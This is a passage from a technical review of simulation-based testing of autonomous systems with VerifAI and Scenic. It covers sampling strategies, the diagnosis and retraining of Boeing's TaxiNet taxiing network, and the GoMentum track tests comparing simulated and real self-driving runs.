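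Each update halves the probability of a colour that doesn't appear among the worst runs, so blue would fall to 0.6 per cent after five updates. If blue cars cause failures only in rare conditions, a few unlucky batches can make the sampler almost stop generating them.

Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added the bandit sampler to deal with this problem. Its name comes from a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown odds. Here, each bucket is a machine and each counterexample is a win. After t tests in total, a bucket that has had n of them gets the score

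share of its tests that failed + √( 2 ln t / n )

and the sampler picks the bucket with the highest score. Suppose there have been 100 tests. A bucket with 20 failures in 50 tests scores 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83, while one with a single failure in 5 tests scores 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56. The sampler therefore tries the second bucket, although its failure rate is lower, because five tests reveal little about it.

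Viswanadha and colleagues compared the Halton, cross-entropy and bandit samplers on seven driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator, with 30 minutes for each. The ego vehicle had to stay at least 5 metres from other vehicles, measured between their centres. The bandit sampler found slightly fewer counterexamples than cross-entropy and more than Halton, and it spread its tests more widely than cross-entropy. The bandit and cross-entropy samplers choose a bucket for each parameter separately, so they cannot directly learn that two values are dangerous only together. The errors of Sim-ATAV's detector, for example, depended on the combination of the car's colour and model.

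Running five simulations at once made the search between 2.7 and 5.0 times as fast, depending on the scenario. In *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation*, Indaheng, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested a network that predicts where other cars will go. Their search ran 3.1 times as fast with five simulations at once. The speedup was less than fivefold partly because VerifAI still chose the tests one after another. Counterexamples made up 3 per cent of the tests in their easiest scenarios, where oncoming cars mostly drove straight, and 51 per cent in the hardest, where a car turned left across a junction.

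### Several ranked requirements

A car has to satisfy many requirements at once, and some matter more than others. Viswanadha and colleagues let the user rank them in a rulebook, a diagram with arrows from more important requirements to less important ones. The ranking can be partial, leaving some pairs unordered. One run counts as worse than another if, for every requirement on which it scores better, it scores worse on some higher-ranked requirement. If neither run is worse than the other, the sampler keeps both.

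The team tested this at a junction where five other vehicles drive towards the ego vehicle. Each requirement is for the ego vehicle to stay at least 5 metres from one of them. The table shows the largest number of requirements violated in the search.

| Ranking | One simulation at a time | Five at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| All five in order | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial ranking | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

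For comparison, the team merged the five requirements into one, which a run violated only by coming too close to all five vehicles. Cross-entropy sampling then found no violation. This is the same masking problem as in S-TaLiRo, because coming dangerously close to four vehicles doesn't improve a run's score if the fifth stays far away. The results suggest that a ranking helps too, but the differences are only one requirement each, and the team doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated searches.

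Chang and colleagues use a ranking of requirements to give each run a single score. Each violated requirement adds 2^m to the score, where m is the number of requirements ranked below it. In their example, four requirements have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1. A run that violates the first and one of the last two scores 9. Violating only the first scores 8, which is more than the 6 for violating the other three together. Their benchmark formalises 19 driving rules, from avoiding pedestrians to staying in the centre of the lane. In 2024, Chang, Xu and colleagues extended the search to rankings that change during a run.

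### The orange car and the traffic cones

In the best-known VerifAI case, a simulated car has to drive around a broken-down car and some traffic cones blocking its lane. The car follows its lane with ordinary line-detection software. A neural network based on SqueezeDet estimates the distance to the cones, and the car starts to change lanes when this estimate drops below 15 metres. The requirement, written in MTL, is that the car keeps a minimum distance from the cones and does not overshoot when changing lanes.

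Dreossi and colleagues took one scene generated by Scenic and let VerifAI make small changes to the positions and directions of all objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the ego's speed and reaction time. The active samplers, guided by robustness, found violations efficiently. In one violation, the broken-down car was orange and the network detected it instead of the cones. The ego began to change lanes too early, completed only part of the manoeuvre and crashed.

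A February 2019 preprint of the paper gives a different account of the same scene, in which the network fails to detect the cones in front of the orange car and the ego changes lanes too late. The published version presumably corrects this account. Both versions attribute the failure to the network confusing the cones with the car, but an engineer would need to know which is right, because a late reaction and an early one need different fixes.

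In a simpler case, the team tested a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. VerifAI varied the cart's starting position and tilt and the mass and length of the pole. A run failed if the pole leaned too far or the cart moved too far, with limits slightly looser than the 12 degrees and 2.4 metres used in training. The network failed in 38 of 1,000 tests, although it had seemed reliable. The paper calls the sampling guided in the text but random in the caption. The 3.8 per cent failure rate is an estimate of how often the network fails within the chosen ranges if the sampling was random, but shows only that failures exist if it was guided.

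### Error tables and retraining

A single counterexample shows that orange can cause a failure, but not whether colour or distance usually does. To find that out, an engineer needs to compare many counterexamples in the error table. For features without a natural order, such as the type of car, VerifAI lists the most common values. For numerical features, it applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the failing cases vary most.

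These patterns can mislead when an active sampler has chosen the tests. After the update in the colour example, 45 per cent of new tests contain an orange car, so about 45 per cent of the failures would involve orange cars even if colour made no difference. The engineer therefore has to compare the failures with the runs that passed, which VerifAI can save in a second table. This option is off in the basic example in its documentation but on in the example for Scenic programs with behaviours.

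Developers can also add the counterexamples to a network's training data. VerifAI can select them at random from the table, select the most similar cases, or generate new cases along the directions that the analysis found. Dreossi and colleagues report that retraining SqueezeDet on counterexample images improved its accuracy. The tutorial's version of the test varies the background, the cars and the image quality, and checks only whether the network recognises the cars. The test involves no driving, so better accuracy on it does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

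### Analysing the network and the car separately

Running the whole car for every image is slow, and most of the network's mistakes may be harmless. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, therefore split the search in two. Their method predates VerifAI and works in four steps:

1. Replace the network with a perfect one and find the starting conditions in which the car is safe.
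2. Replace it with one that is always wrong and do the same. Conditions that are safe with the perfect network but not with the wrong one form the region of uncertainty, where the network's answers matter.
3. Test the real network on its own, using images that match this region, and collect its mistakes.
4. Run the complete system on those mistakes to see which ones cause a violation.

In the main experiment, a car with automatic emergency braking approaches a stationary car, starting up to 60 metres away at up to 40 miles per hour. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the braking system relies on a camera and an image classifier, so the region of uncertainty lies in that range.

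The team used AlexNet as the classifier and generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested 1,000 pictures and interpolated between the results to build a map of where AlexNet fails. AlexNet often missed cars in the middle of the road, perhaps because few of its training images showed cars there. The map's predictions differed from AlexNet's results on 8.7 per cent of 300 further pictures, so the team could only use it to pick candidates for the last step.

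| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness | Robustness after moving the other car sideways |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | not reported |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | 12.41 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | not reported |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | not reported |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | not reported |

The first three candidates were real counterexamples, and the last three were not. The most convincing evidence is in the final column. The team kept the speed and distance the same but moved the other car to a place where the classifier should recognise it, and the collision no longer happened. This is much stronger evidence that the classifier caused the crash than a misclassification and a collision in the same run.

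The team also tested a case in which a second network, Inception-v3, misclassified a car 4.88 metres away. The error made no difference because the braking system does not use the camera at that distance. Someone who tested only the network would have counted it as a failure like any other.

The method has two weak points. A user had to define by hand which picture corresponds to which distance, and a mistake there would send the search to the wrong images. Step 2 also assumes that an always-wrong network is the worst case. A network that alternates between right and wrong answers might make the car brake and release repeatedly, which neither replacement would cause. The region of uncertainty could then be too small.

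In a second experiment, the team skipped the first two steps. They looked for images in which a small network failed to recognise a cow on the road, then ran those scenes in a driving simulator. Most ended in a collision, although the network had been right on 95 per cent of its validation images.

### Reusing tests from short stretches of road

*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built into VerifAI that divides the road, rather than the car, into pieces. It estimates how often a car satisfies a requirement on a long route from separate tests on a straight road, a junction, a roundabout and a curve. A car that leaves one piece at high speed enters the next at high speed, so the method gives more weight to tests that began in a state the previous piece tends to produce. It also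 tracks how much of the requirement's allowance the car has used, such as whether it has already made the one near-stop allowed.

The team ran 1,000 simulations of each piece and 1,000 of each complete route, then compared the results. One requirement forbids the car from driving very slowly for more than three consecutive steps. For a straight road followed by a junction, the estimate from the separate pieces was 70.7 per cent, and the estimate from the complete route was 67.5 per cent. Most of the 28 comparisons were about as close, but one differed by nearly 12 percentage points. The method works poorly if cars arrive at a piece in states that its separate tests rarely covered, and it assumes that the car's decisions depend only on its current state.

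### Parameters that nobody chose

All these searches cover only the parameters that someone decided to vary. For example, in the version of the traffic-cone test in VerifAI's documentation, the colour of the broken-down car has a red value between 0.5 and 1, a green value between 0.25 and 0.75, and a blue value between 0 and 0.5. Most of these colours are shades of orange and brown, and none is white, black or bright blue. A search over this range can show that an orange car causes trouble, but it can't establish that a white car would be safe. The test also doesn't vary the weather or the time of day, so successful runs, however many, would be no evidence about fog or darkness.

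Engineers can use records of real accidents to decide what to include. Indaheng and colleagues based their library of 25 Scenic programs on American crash statistics and two driving datasets. Chang and colleagues used a language model to help turn collision reports into Scenic programs. Both approaches draw on past situations, so they may miss new kinds of failure. Engineers also cannot vary everything, because the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

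## TaxiNet: testing, diagnosing and retraining an aircraft taxiing system

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) use VerifAI and Scenic to search for failures, trace them to causes, retrain the network and test it again.

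Boeing built TaxiNet for a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the programme also tested safety monitors on a small real aircraft, and the monitors made it steer around an obstacle and stop when something obscured the camera. TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody meant to deploy, and the tests described below all took place in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator.

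Boeing has kept working on automated taxiing. In 2025, a Cessna Caravan taxied at a NASA site in California with pilots monitoring it, and Boeing (2025) says that tests on a commercial jetliner may follow. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing is working with the European Union's aviation regulator on what such systems must do to be approved.

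### The system and its requirement

TaxiNet's camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error (how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's). A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. In the version analysed in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), the steering angle is

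−0.74 × cross-track error − 0.44 × heading error

Under this rule, a perception error becomes a driving error. If the network always places the aircraft 2 metres too far to the left, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, and the aircraft settles 2 metres to the right of the centreline. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) reports similar behaviour in a taxiing system tested in X-Plane. In many simulations, the aircraft followed an imaginary line parallel to the centreline and more than 5 metres from it.

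Boeing's main requirement was that TaxiNet keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues write it in MTL as

□( CTE ≤ 1.5 )

where CTE is the cross-track error. CTE has to mean an absolute value here. If it were a signed number, positive to the right, an aircraft 20 metres to the left would have a CTE of −20 and would satisfy the formula. The 2024 study avoids the problem by writing |cte|.

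The team also wanted to test whether TaxiNet could recover from a bad position, so they let the aircraft start up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline. If the starting position is uniformly random within that range, 81 per cent of runs begin more than 1.5 metres off and violate Boeing's requirement before the aircraft has moved. The team therefore used a weaker formula for these runs:

◇[0,10] □( CTE ≤ 1.5 )

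The aircraft has to be within 1.5 metres of the centreline from 10 seconds until the run ends at 30 seconds. The robustness is therefore 1.5 minus the largest offset, in metres, during those 20 seconds. For example, if an aircraft starts 6 metres off, reaches the centreline after 8 seconds and drifts out to 2.2 metres near the end, its robustness is −0.7.

Nothing that happens in the first 10 seconds can violate the weaker formula. An aircraft could briefly leave the runway and still pass, so the team also reports how often it left the runway.

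### The first 4,000 runs

The Scenic program for the search varied six things:

- the aircraft's sideways position, up to 8 metres from the centreline
- its distance along the runway, up to 2,000 metres
- its heading, up to 30 degrees away from the centreline
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, with six options from clear to stormy
- the amount of rain

Two-thirds of the scenes had no rain. In the rest, the program allowed only cloud types that can produce rain. At first the team also varied a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it because it made almost no difference.

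They chose the ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time. This avoids the problem in some of the Sim-ATAV tests, where no car could have prevented the collision.

Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it had used for training, so they didn't know where the gaps in the training data might be. After a first round of experiments, they learned how Boeing had trained the network, then trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The results were qualitatively the same, and the published numbers come from the second round.

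In more than 4,000 randomly sampled runs, TaxiNet satisfied the weaker requirement only 55.2 per cent of the time and left the runway entirely in 9.1 per cent of runs. Because the sampling was random, these percentages estimate how often TaxiNet fails under the conditions in the program, and with this many runs they should be accurate to within a percentage point or two. They do not estimate how often it would fail at an airport, where an aircraft would rarely start 8 metres off the centreline and 30 degrees off course.

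### From failures to causes

VerifAI's error table held the parameter values and robustness of every run. There were only six parameters, so the team could look for patterns by plotting robustness against each one, without the toolkit's automatic analysis.

The plot for time of day showed that TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning. The team attributes the early failures to dim light.

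The plot for distance along the runway was mostly flat, with a deep drop for runs that started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres. Robustness there fell to around −30, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings.

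At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much better under them. Brightness could not explain this, because TaxiNet performed very well at noon, the brightest time of day. When the team compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow, which is much fainter under clouds, enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon.

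To test whether the shadow was responsible, the team wrote a new Scenic program that varied only the time of day, keeping the sky clear and the starting position fixed. They ran it once as usual and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon in the first run, but the fluctuations disappeared without shadows.

The shadow test is much better evidence than a pattern in the error table. In the table, a clear afternoon sky goes together with bright light, strong contrast and a visible shadow, any of which might cause the failures. Switching off shadows changes nothing else in the image, which is hardly possible on a real runway. The team did not run a similar test for the other two plausible causes, dim light and hidden markings. They could have done so by brightening the early-morning images and painting the centreline across the intersection.

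These three causes do not account for every failure. Some runs failed at good times of day and on good stretches of runway, often because the aircraft started at an extreme angle or far from the centreline.

### Testing the controller with true positions

To find out whether the network or the controller was at fault, Fremont and colleagues reran the counterexamples with the simulator's true cross-track and heading errors in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then satisfied the requirement every time. The controller can therefore handle all of these situations given correct estimates, so the network's errors caused the failures.

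However, the test does not show that the network must be retrained. A different controller might cope with the same errors, for instance by slowing down or ignoring an estimate that jumps several metres between two images.

It also doesn't show which of the network's errors matter. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) studied this question on a TaxiNet network in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. From some starting positions, the network's estimate was far off but the aircraft recovered and stayed on the runway. From others, the initial error was small but the aircraft eventually left the runway. An engineer who collected only the images with the largest errors would therefore retrain on some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones.

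### Retraining on new images

Fremont and colleagues first retrained the network on images from the same Scenic program they used for testing, taking one image from each scene. They kept the training settings and the number of images the same as Boeing's, so any improvement had to come from the choice of images. For a second network, they used the same program with Halton sampling, which spreads the scenes more evenly.

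Neither network handled the intersection well. For a third, the team changed the program so that 50 per cent of the images came from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, up from 20 per cent. They also raised the share from the first 400 metres from 20 to 35 per cent, because the retrained networks also performed poorly there.

| Training images | Runs that satisfied the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
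| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton samples from the test program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the gain came from the first step, which did not target any particular failure. The retrained networks performed consistently throughout the day and under every type of cloud, so the problems with shadows and early-morning light disappeared. Halton sampling changed the success rate by only one point, which could be due to chance, but it cut the share of runs that left the runway by a factor of more than six.

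The third network rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. It also did worse than the other two on the rest of the runway. The stretch from 400 to 1,200 metres now supplied only 10 per cent of the images, down from 40 per cent in the original program. The team suggests that a larger training set might help.

The new training images and the test runs came from the same runway and nearly the same program, so these results show that TaxiNet improved under conditions like those it had trained on. They are not evidence about other airports or taxiing at night. The team points out that a failure rate of 14 per cent is far too high for a safety-critical system.

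VerifAI could also find the weak spots automatically. The team ran cross-entropy sampling on the first retrained network for about 1,200 runs. By the end, the sampler placed 79 per cent of its tests between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16 per cent between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, and 5 per cent in the first 200 metres, the same stretches the team had picked out by eye from the plots.

### When extra counterexamples made things worse

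The three networks in the table trained on entirely new sets of images. A cheaper option is to keep the existing network and images, add some counterexamples and continue training. Fremont and colleagues tried this with the first retrained network, which had satisfied the requirement in 82 per cent of runs. They added 20 per cent more images and trained for another 20 epochs (passes through the training images), using three kinds of extra image:

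| Extra images | Runs that satisfied the requirement |
| --- | --- |
| More random scenes from the test program | 85% |
| Scenes from the failure distribution that VerifAI had learned | 82% |
| Scenes near the intersection, 1,350 to 1,550 metres | 73% |

Retraining on additional ordinary images improved the network slightly, and retraining on the learned failures brought no overall gain. The intersection images, which targeted the worst known failure, made the network considerably worse than before.

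The proportions do not support the explanation that the intersection images crowded out the ordinary ones. The stretch from 1,350 to 1,550 metres is a tenth of the runway, so it supplied about 10 per cent of the original images. After the addition, it supplied 30 out of every 120, or 25 per cent. For the network that reached 86 per cent, half of the training images came from a 400-metre stretch that contains this one, so this stretch again supplied about 25 per cent. The two networks were trained on roughly the same proportion of intersection images, yet their success rates differed by 13 points.

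Other differences may explain the gap. One network was trained on a new set, while the other continued from an earlier network. The successful one kept the ordinary validation set, the separate images developers use to judge progress during training. For the unsuccessful one, the team added intersection images to the validation set as well, so a network that was getting worse on the rest of the runway might still have looked good. Chance could also have played a part, because the paper reports only one network for each method, and networks trained in the same way can differ.

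*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, an earlier Berkeley paper (2018), found that adding misclassified images to the training set improved an object detector, and argued that such images contain information the network has not yet learned. This does not conflict with the TaxiNet result, because the 2018 paper measured accuracy on images, not driving. But engineers can't assume that training on counterexamples will make a system safer, so they need to repeat the full range of tests after retraining, including the conditions in which the old network did well. Retesting TaxiNet only at the intersection could have missed a decline elsewhere.

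Even when retraining on counterexamples works, it can slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary images. In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019), one form of retraining raised a classifier's accuracy on newly generated counterexamples of the same kind from 68.5 to 91.0 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 99.1 to 97.8 per cent.

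### Did later work repeat the gains?

The 2024 study by Chakraborty and colleagues, which also used X-Plane, is the closest repetition. They estimated the complete set of starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway within 10 seconds, rather than sampling runs. To do this, they trained a second neural network, using about a million simulated images, to predict how close the aircraft would come to the runway's edge. The process took about 15 hours and produced an approximation, not a proof. They estimate that simulating a million full runs would have taken 70 days.

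The unsafe set also showed that, in the morning, TaxiNet sometimes mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night, the marking was too dark to cause this error, so an aircraft starting from the same position stayed on the runway.

The team then added images from the unsafe set to TaxiNet's public training data and continued training the existing network. They duplicated the failure images to give them enough influence, but kept the original images to limit forgetting, the loss of abilities a network already had. The unsafe set shrank by 20 per cent. On a runway in Atlanta that had supplied none of the added images, the network's prediction error fell by 10 per cent over 125 random runs.

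The gains held but were modest and uneven. From some starting positions in Atlanta, the retrained network did worse than the old one, which the team attributes to forgetting. It also failed where another runway merged from the right, a feature absent from the added images. This resembles the intersection problem from 2020. Both studies ran the cycle only once, so neither shows whether repeating it would remove the remaining failures or keep replacing them with new ones.

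Chakraborty and colleagues also tried adding a monitor that recognises dangerous images, without changing the network. Each alarm slowed the aircraft slightly, and repeated alarms could eventually stop it. This shrank the unsafe set by 42 per cent, about twice as much as retraining did. However, this measure counts an aircraft that stops on the runway as safe, even though it is no longer taxiing. False alarms were also common at some airports. In San Francisco, with the monitor set to miss very few failures, it classified only 70 to 72 per cent of images correctly.

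Research on cars has produced larger gains. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses a driving network's failures before generating new training scenes, much as Fremont's team did by hand. Its program records which parts of the image influenced the network, how uncertain the network was and how abruptly its commands changed. A vision-language model uses this record to describe what went wrong, and a language model designs scenes that should provoke the same mistake. The program rejects scenes in which no driver could avoid a collision.

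Retraining on these scenes raised the average success rates of four driving networks from 22–37 per cent to 86–93 per cent. Two other methods, which rely more on a language model's general knowledge of traffic, reached at most 70 per cent. But the test may have favoured SPHINX, because it used a pool of critical scenes from all the methods, including SPHINX itself. The test also did not measure whether the networks became worse at ordinary driving.

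Forgetting remains a problem in newer driving models. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that retraining a whole planning network brought only small gains and caused severe forgetting. Its own method reduced forgetting by 41 per cent compared with full retraining by reinforcement learning. An older technique, which limits changes to the weights that matter for earlier tasks, left the largest share of hard cases unsolved, so protecting old abilities can make it harder to fix new failures. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) introduces a benchmark for forgetting in driving models built on vision-language models, particularly in rare and dangerous scenes. The paper's method reduces forgetting by storing new driving knowledge in an add-on module and leaving the original model unchanged.

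An overall success rate can hide this kind of damage. If TaxiNet's rate rises from 82 to 86 per cent on the same 1,000 test scenes, 40 more scenes succeed than before. That could mean that 40 failures became successes and nothing else changed, or that 140 failures became successes and 100 successes became failures. Counting the changes in each direction shows which happened. *RefineFly* (2026), a study of drones that follow written instructions using camera images, compares two training methods this way, one with a memory of past failures and one without. It runs both trained networks on the same tasks and counts the tasks that each completes and the other fails.

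## GoMentum: repeating simulated tests with a real car

The TaxiNet tests ran entirely in a simulator, so they do not show whether a real aircraft would fail in the same situations. Fremont, Kim and colleagues investigated this question for a self-driving car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They used Scenic and VerifAI to find dangerous situations in simulation, then repeated some of them with a real car at GoMentum Station, a 2,100-acre test site in Concord, California. The researchers came from the University of California, the motoring organisation AAA and LG Electronics, which developed the driving simulator.

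### The digital twin and the hesitating pedestrian

The team first built a digital twin, a virtual copy of one of the site's urban areas. They drove around the area recording lidar scans and camera images, turned the scans into a 3D surface that includes the road's bumps and cracks, and covered it with textures from the images. They then marked the lanes, signs and crossings. The simulated car and the real one used the same maps.

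In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction and meets a pedestrian who starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The pedestrian walks in a straight line at 1 m/s. The Scenic program fixes both starting positions and draws three parameters uniformly from these ranges:

- the delay before the pedestrian starts to walk, 7 to 15 seconds
- the distance the pedestrian walks before hesitating, 4 to 7 metres
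- the length of the hesitation, 1 to 3 seconds

The requirement, in MTL, is

□( distance > 2.5 )

where the distance is in metres, from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, but its side is only 0.95 metres away. A pedestrian at the limit is thus about 40 centimetres from the bumper if they are in front of the car, and about 1.5 metres from the door if they are beside it.

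VerifAI ran 1,294 tests, and 2 per cent violated the requirement.

### Choosing seven tests

The team plotted robustness against the parameters to see where the failures were. Most formed one cluster at short walking distances. Others occurred when the pedestrian started late, but the team left those out because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

The researchers chose two unsafe tests from the cluster (F1 and F2), three marginal tests that passed in simulation but lay close to failing ones (M1 to M3), and two safe tests surrounded by other safe tests (S1 and S2). "Marginal" describes the results of a test's neighbours, so M3 counts as marginal even though it kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation, more than the safe test S1.

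The table shows the closest distance in each run. Values in bold violate the requirement.

| Test | Delay (s) | Walk (m) | Hesitation (s) | Simulation (m) | Track runs (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 10.54 | 4.50 | 2.67 | **2.23** | **2.06**, **2.24**, 4.02, 6.19 |
| F2 | 11.53 | 4.24 | 2.93 | **1.91** | **2.44**, 3.24, **1.58**, **2.24** |
| M1 | 8.50 | 4.23 | 2.13 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
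| M2 | 8.77 | 5.02 | 1.96 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
| M3 | 9.97 | 4.92 | 1.03 | 5.85 | **1.94**, 6.36, 5.73 |
| S1 | 7.64 | 6.88 | 2.85 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
| S2 | 8.39 | 6.33 | 2.50 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

### Twenty-three runs on the track

The real car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ with lidar, cameras and a GPS unit accurate to about 2 centimetres. It ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. This version, from January 2019, was the newest that the car's hardware supported. The pedestrian was a dummy on a platform that a motor pulled across the road.

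The team had planned to start the dummy automatically when the car came within a set distance, but the platform could not do this. They rewrote the scenario to use a delay instead, and someone started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

Five of the eight runs of the unsafe tests violated the requirement, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs of the other tests were safe. If all 23 runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Repeated runs of one test are not fully independent, but the result is good evidence that the simulations could be used to tell dangerous tests from safe ones. The study doesn't show how much better simulation works than other ways of choosing tests, because the team ran no tests that an engineer had picked without the simulator.

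The only violation outside the unsafe tests was a near miss in M3, where the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. S1 also had a close call, at 2.79 metres, although both it and its neighbouring tests were safe in simulation.

The robustness values do not rank these runs by severity, because the team measured distance from the car's centre. The collision has a recorded distance of 2.06 metres, more than the 1.94 metres of the near miss in M3 and the 1.58 metres of a run of F2 in which the car did not touch the dummy. The team planned to measure from the car's surface in future.

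Eight people needed four hours to set up the scenario and calibrate the equipment. About 25 runs then took another half day, at 10 to 15 minutes each. At that rate, repeating all 1,294 simulated tests on the track would take 216 to 324 hours.

### Why the car came too close

To find the causes, Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data in a program that displays what Apollo detects, predicts and plans. They attribute the six violations to three kinds of failure:

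- **Perception (one run).** Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The car braked at first, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and finally hit it.
- **Prediction (one run).** Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so moving forward seemed safe.
- **Planning (four runs, including the near miss in M3).** Apollo alternated between letting the pedestrian cross and trying to go first.

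The paper calls these causes hypotheses. Nobody repeated a run with the suspected fault removed, whereas the TaxiNet team did so by giving the controller true positions. If the hypotheses are right, testing the perception network alone would have missed most of the violations.

### The Skorokhod distance

Seven tests provide little evidence about the other situations in which the car might drive. Conformance testing is a more general approach that measures how far the traces of two systems can differ when both receive the same input. The engineer then works out which requirements still hold despite a difference of that size.

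Comparing two traces moment by moment exaggerates small differences in timing. Suppose cars A and B both drive 20 metres at 10 m/s and stop, but B sets off one second later:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of A (m) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Position of B (m) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

At 3 and 4 seconds the cars are 10 metres apart, although they behave almost identically. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)*, deal with this by using the Skorokhod distance. It allows a retiming r, which stretches or compresses the time axis of one trace without changing the order of events. The distance between traces x and y is

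the minimum, over all retimings r, of max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest gap between x(r(t)) and y(t) )

The first term is the largest shift in time, and the second is the largest mismatch that remains after the shift. In the example, shifting A's journey by one second removes the mismatch, which gives a value of 1. A shift of 0.91 seconds leaves a mismatch of 0.91 metres, and no retiming gives a smaller value, so the distance is 0.91. If B had stopped 10 metres short, no retiming could have removed that gap, and the distance would be 10. One second counts the same as one metre unless the user rescales them.

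Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu prove that if one trace satisfies the formula for a requirement, any trace less than δ away satisfies a relaxed version of the formula. The relaxed version loosens each limit by the most that the limited quantity can change when the signals change by δ. It also widens each time window by 2δ at each end, because the trigger and the response may each move by δ.

For example, if δ = 0.5 and the traces record the distance to the pedestrian directly, "the distance stays above 2.5 metres" becomes "above 2 metres", and "within 2 seconds" becomes "within 3 seconds". An engineer who wants to guarantee that the distance stays above 2.5 metres on the road therefore has to show that it stays above 3 metres in simulation.

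The theorem covers a new test only if δ is a valid bound for that test too. The same team wrote a tool that searches for inputs that make two models' outputs diverge, much as S-TaLiRo searches for violations. It can show that two models differ by at least some amount, but it cannot rule out a larger difference on inputs it has not tried. In one of the team's case studies, two models differed only in the numerical method used to solve their equations, and that was enough to violate a requirement on how quickly the system settles.

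### Too far apart for a guarantee

Fremont and colleagues had accurate GPS records for four of the track runs. For each run, they worked out when the dummy had actually moved, entered those timings into the simulator and ran it five times. They then calculated the average Skorokhod distance between the real car's trajectory and the five simulated ones, and the average distance among the simulated ones.

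| Track run | Track to simulation | Simulation to simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 |
| "S3, run 3" | 5.05 | 2.83 |
| F1, run 1 (the collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 |

No test called S3 appears among the seven, so that label is presumably a misprint.

The distances to the track, about 5 to 11, are far too large to transfer the requirement. Loosening a 2.5-metre limit by 5 metres makes it negative, and every run satisfies a negative limit, even the one that ended in a collision. The team concludes that the simulator was good enough to suggest useful tests but not to guarantee anything about the real car.

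GPS errors, starting the dummy by hand, sparser lidar data in the simulator, and different computers in the car and the laboratory may all have contributed to the gap. Apollo also would not drive from the real car's exact starting position in the simulator, so the team had to move the simulated car slightly. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model the slight uphill slope accurately.

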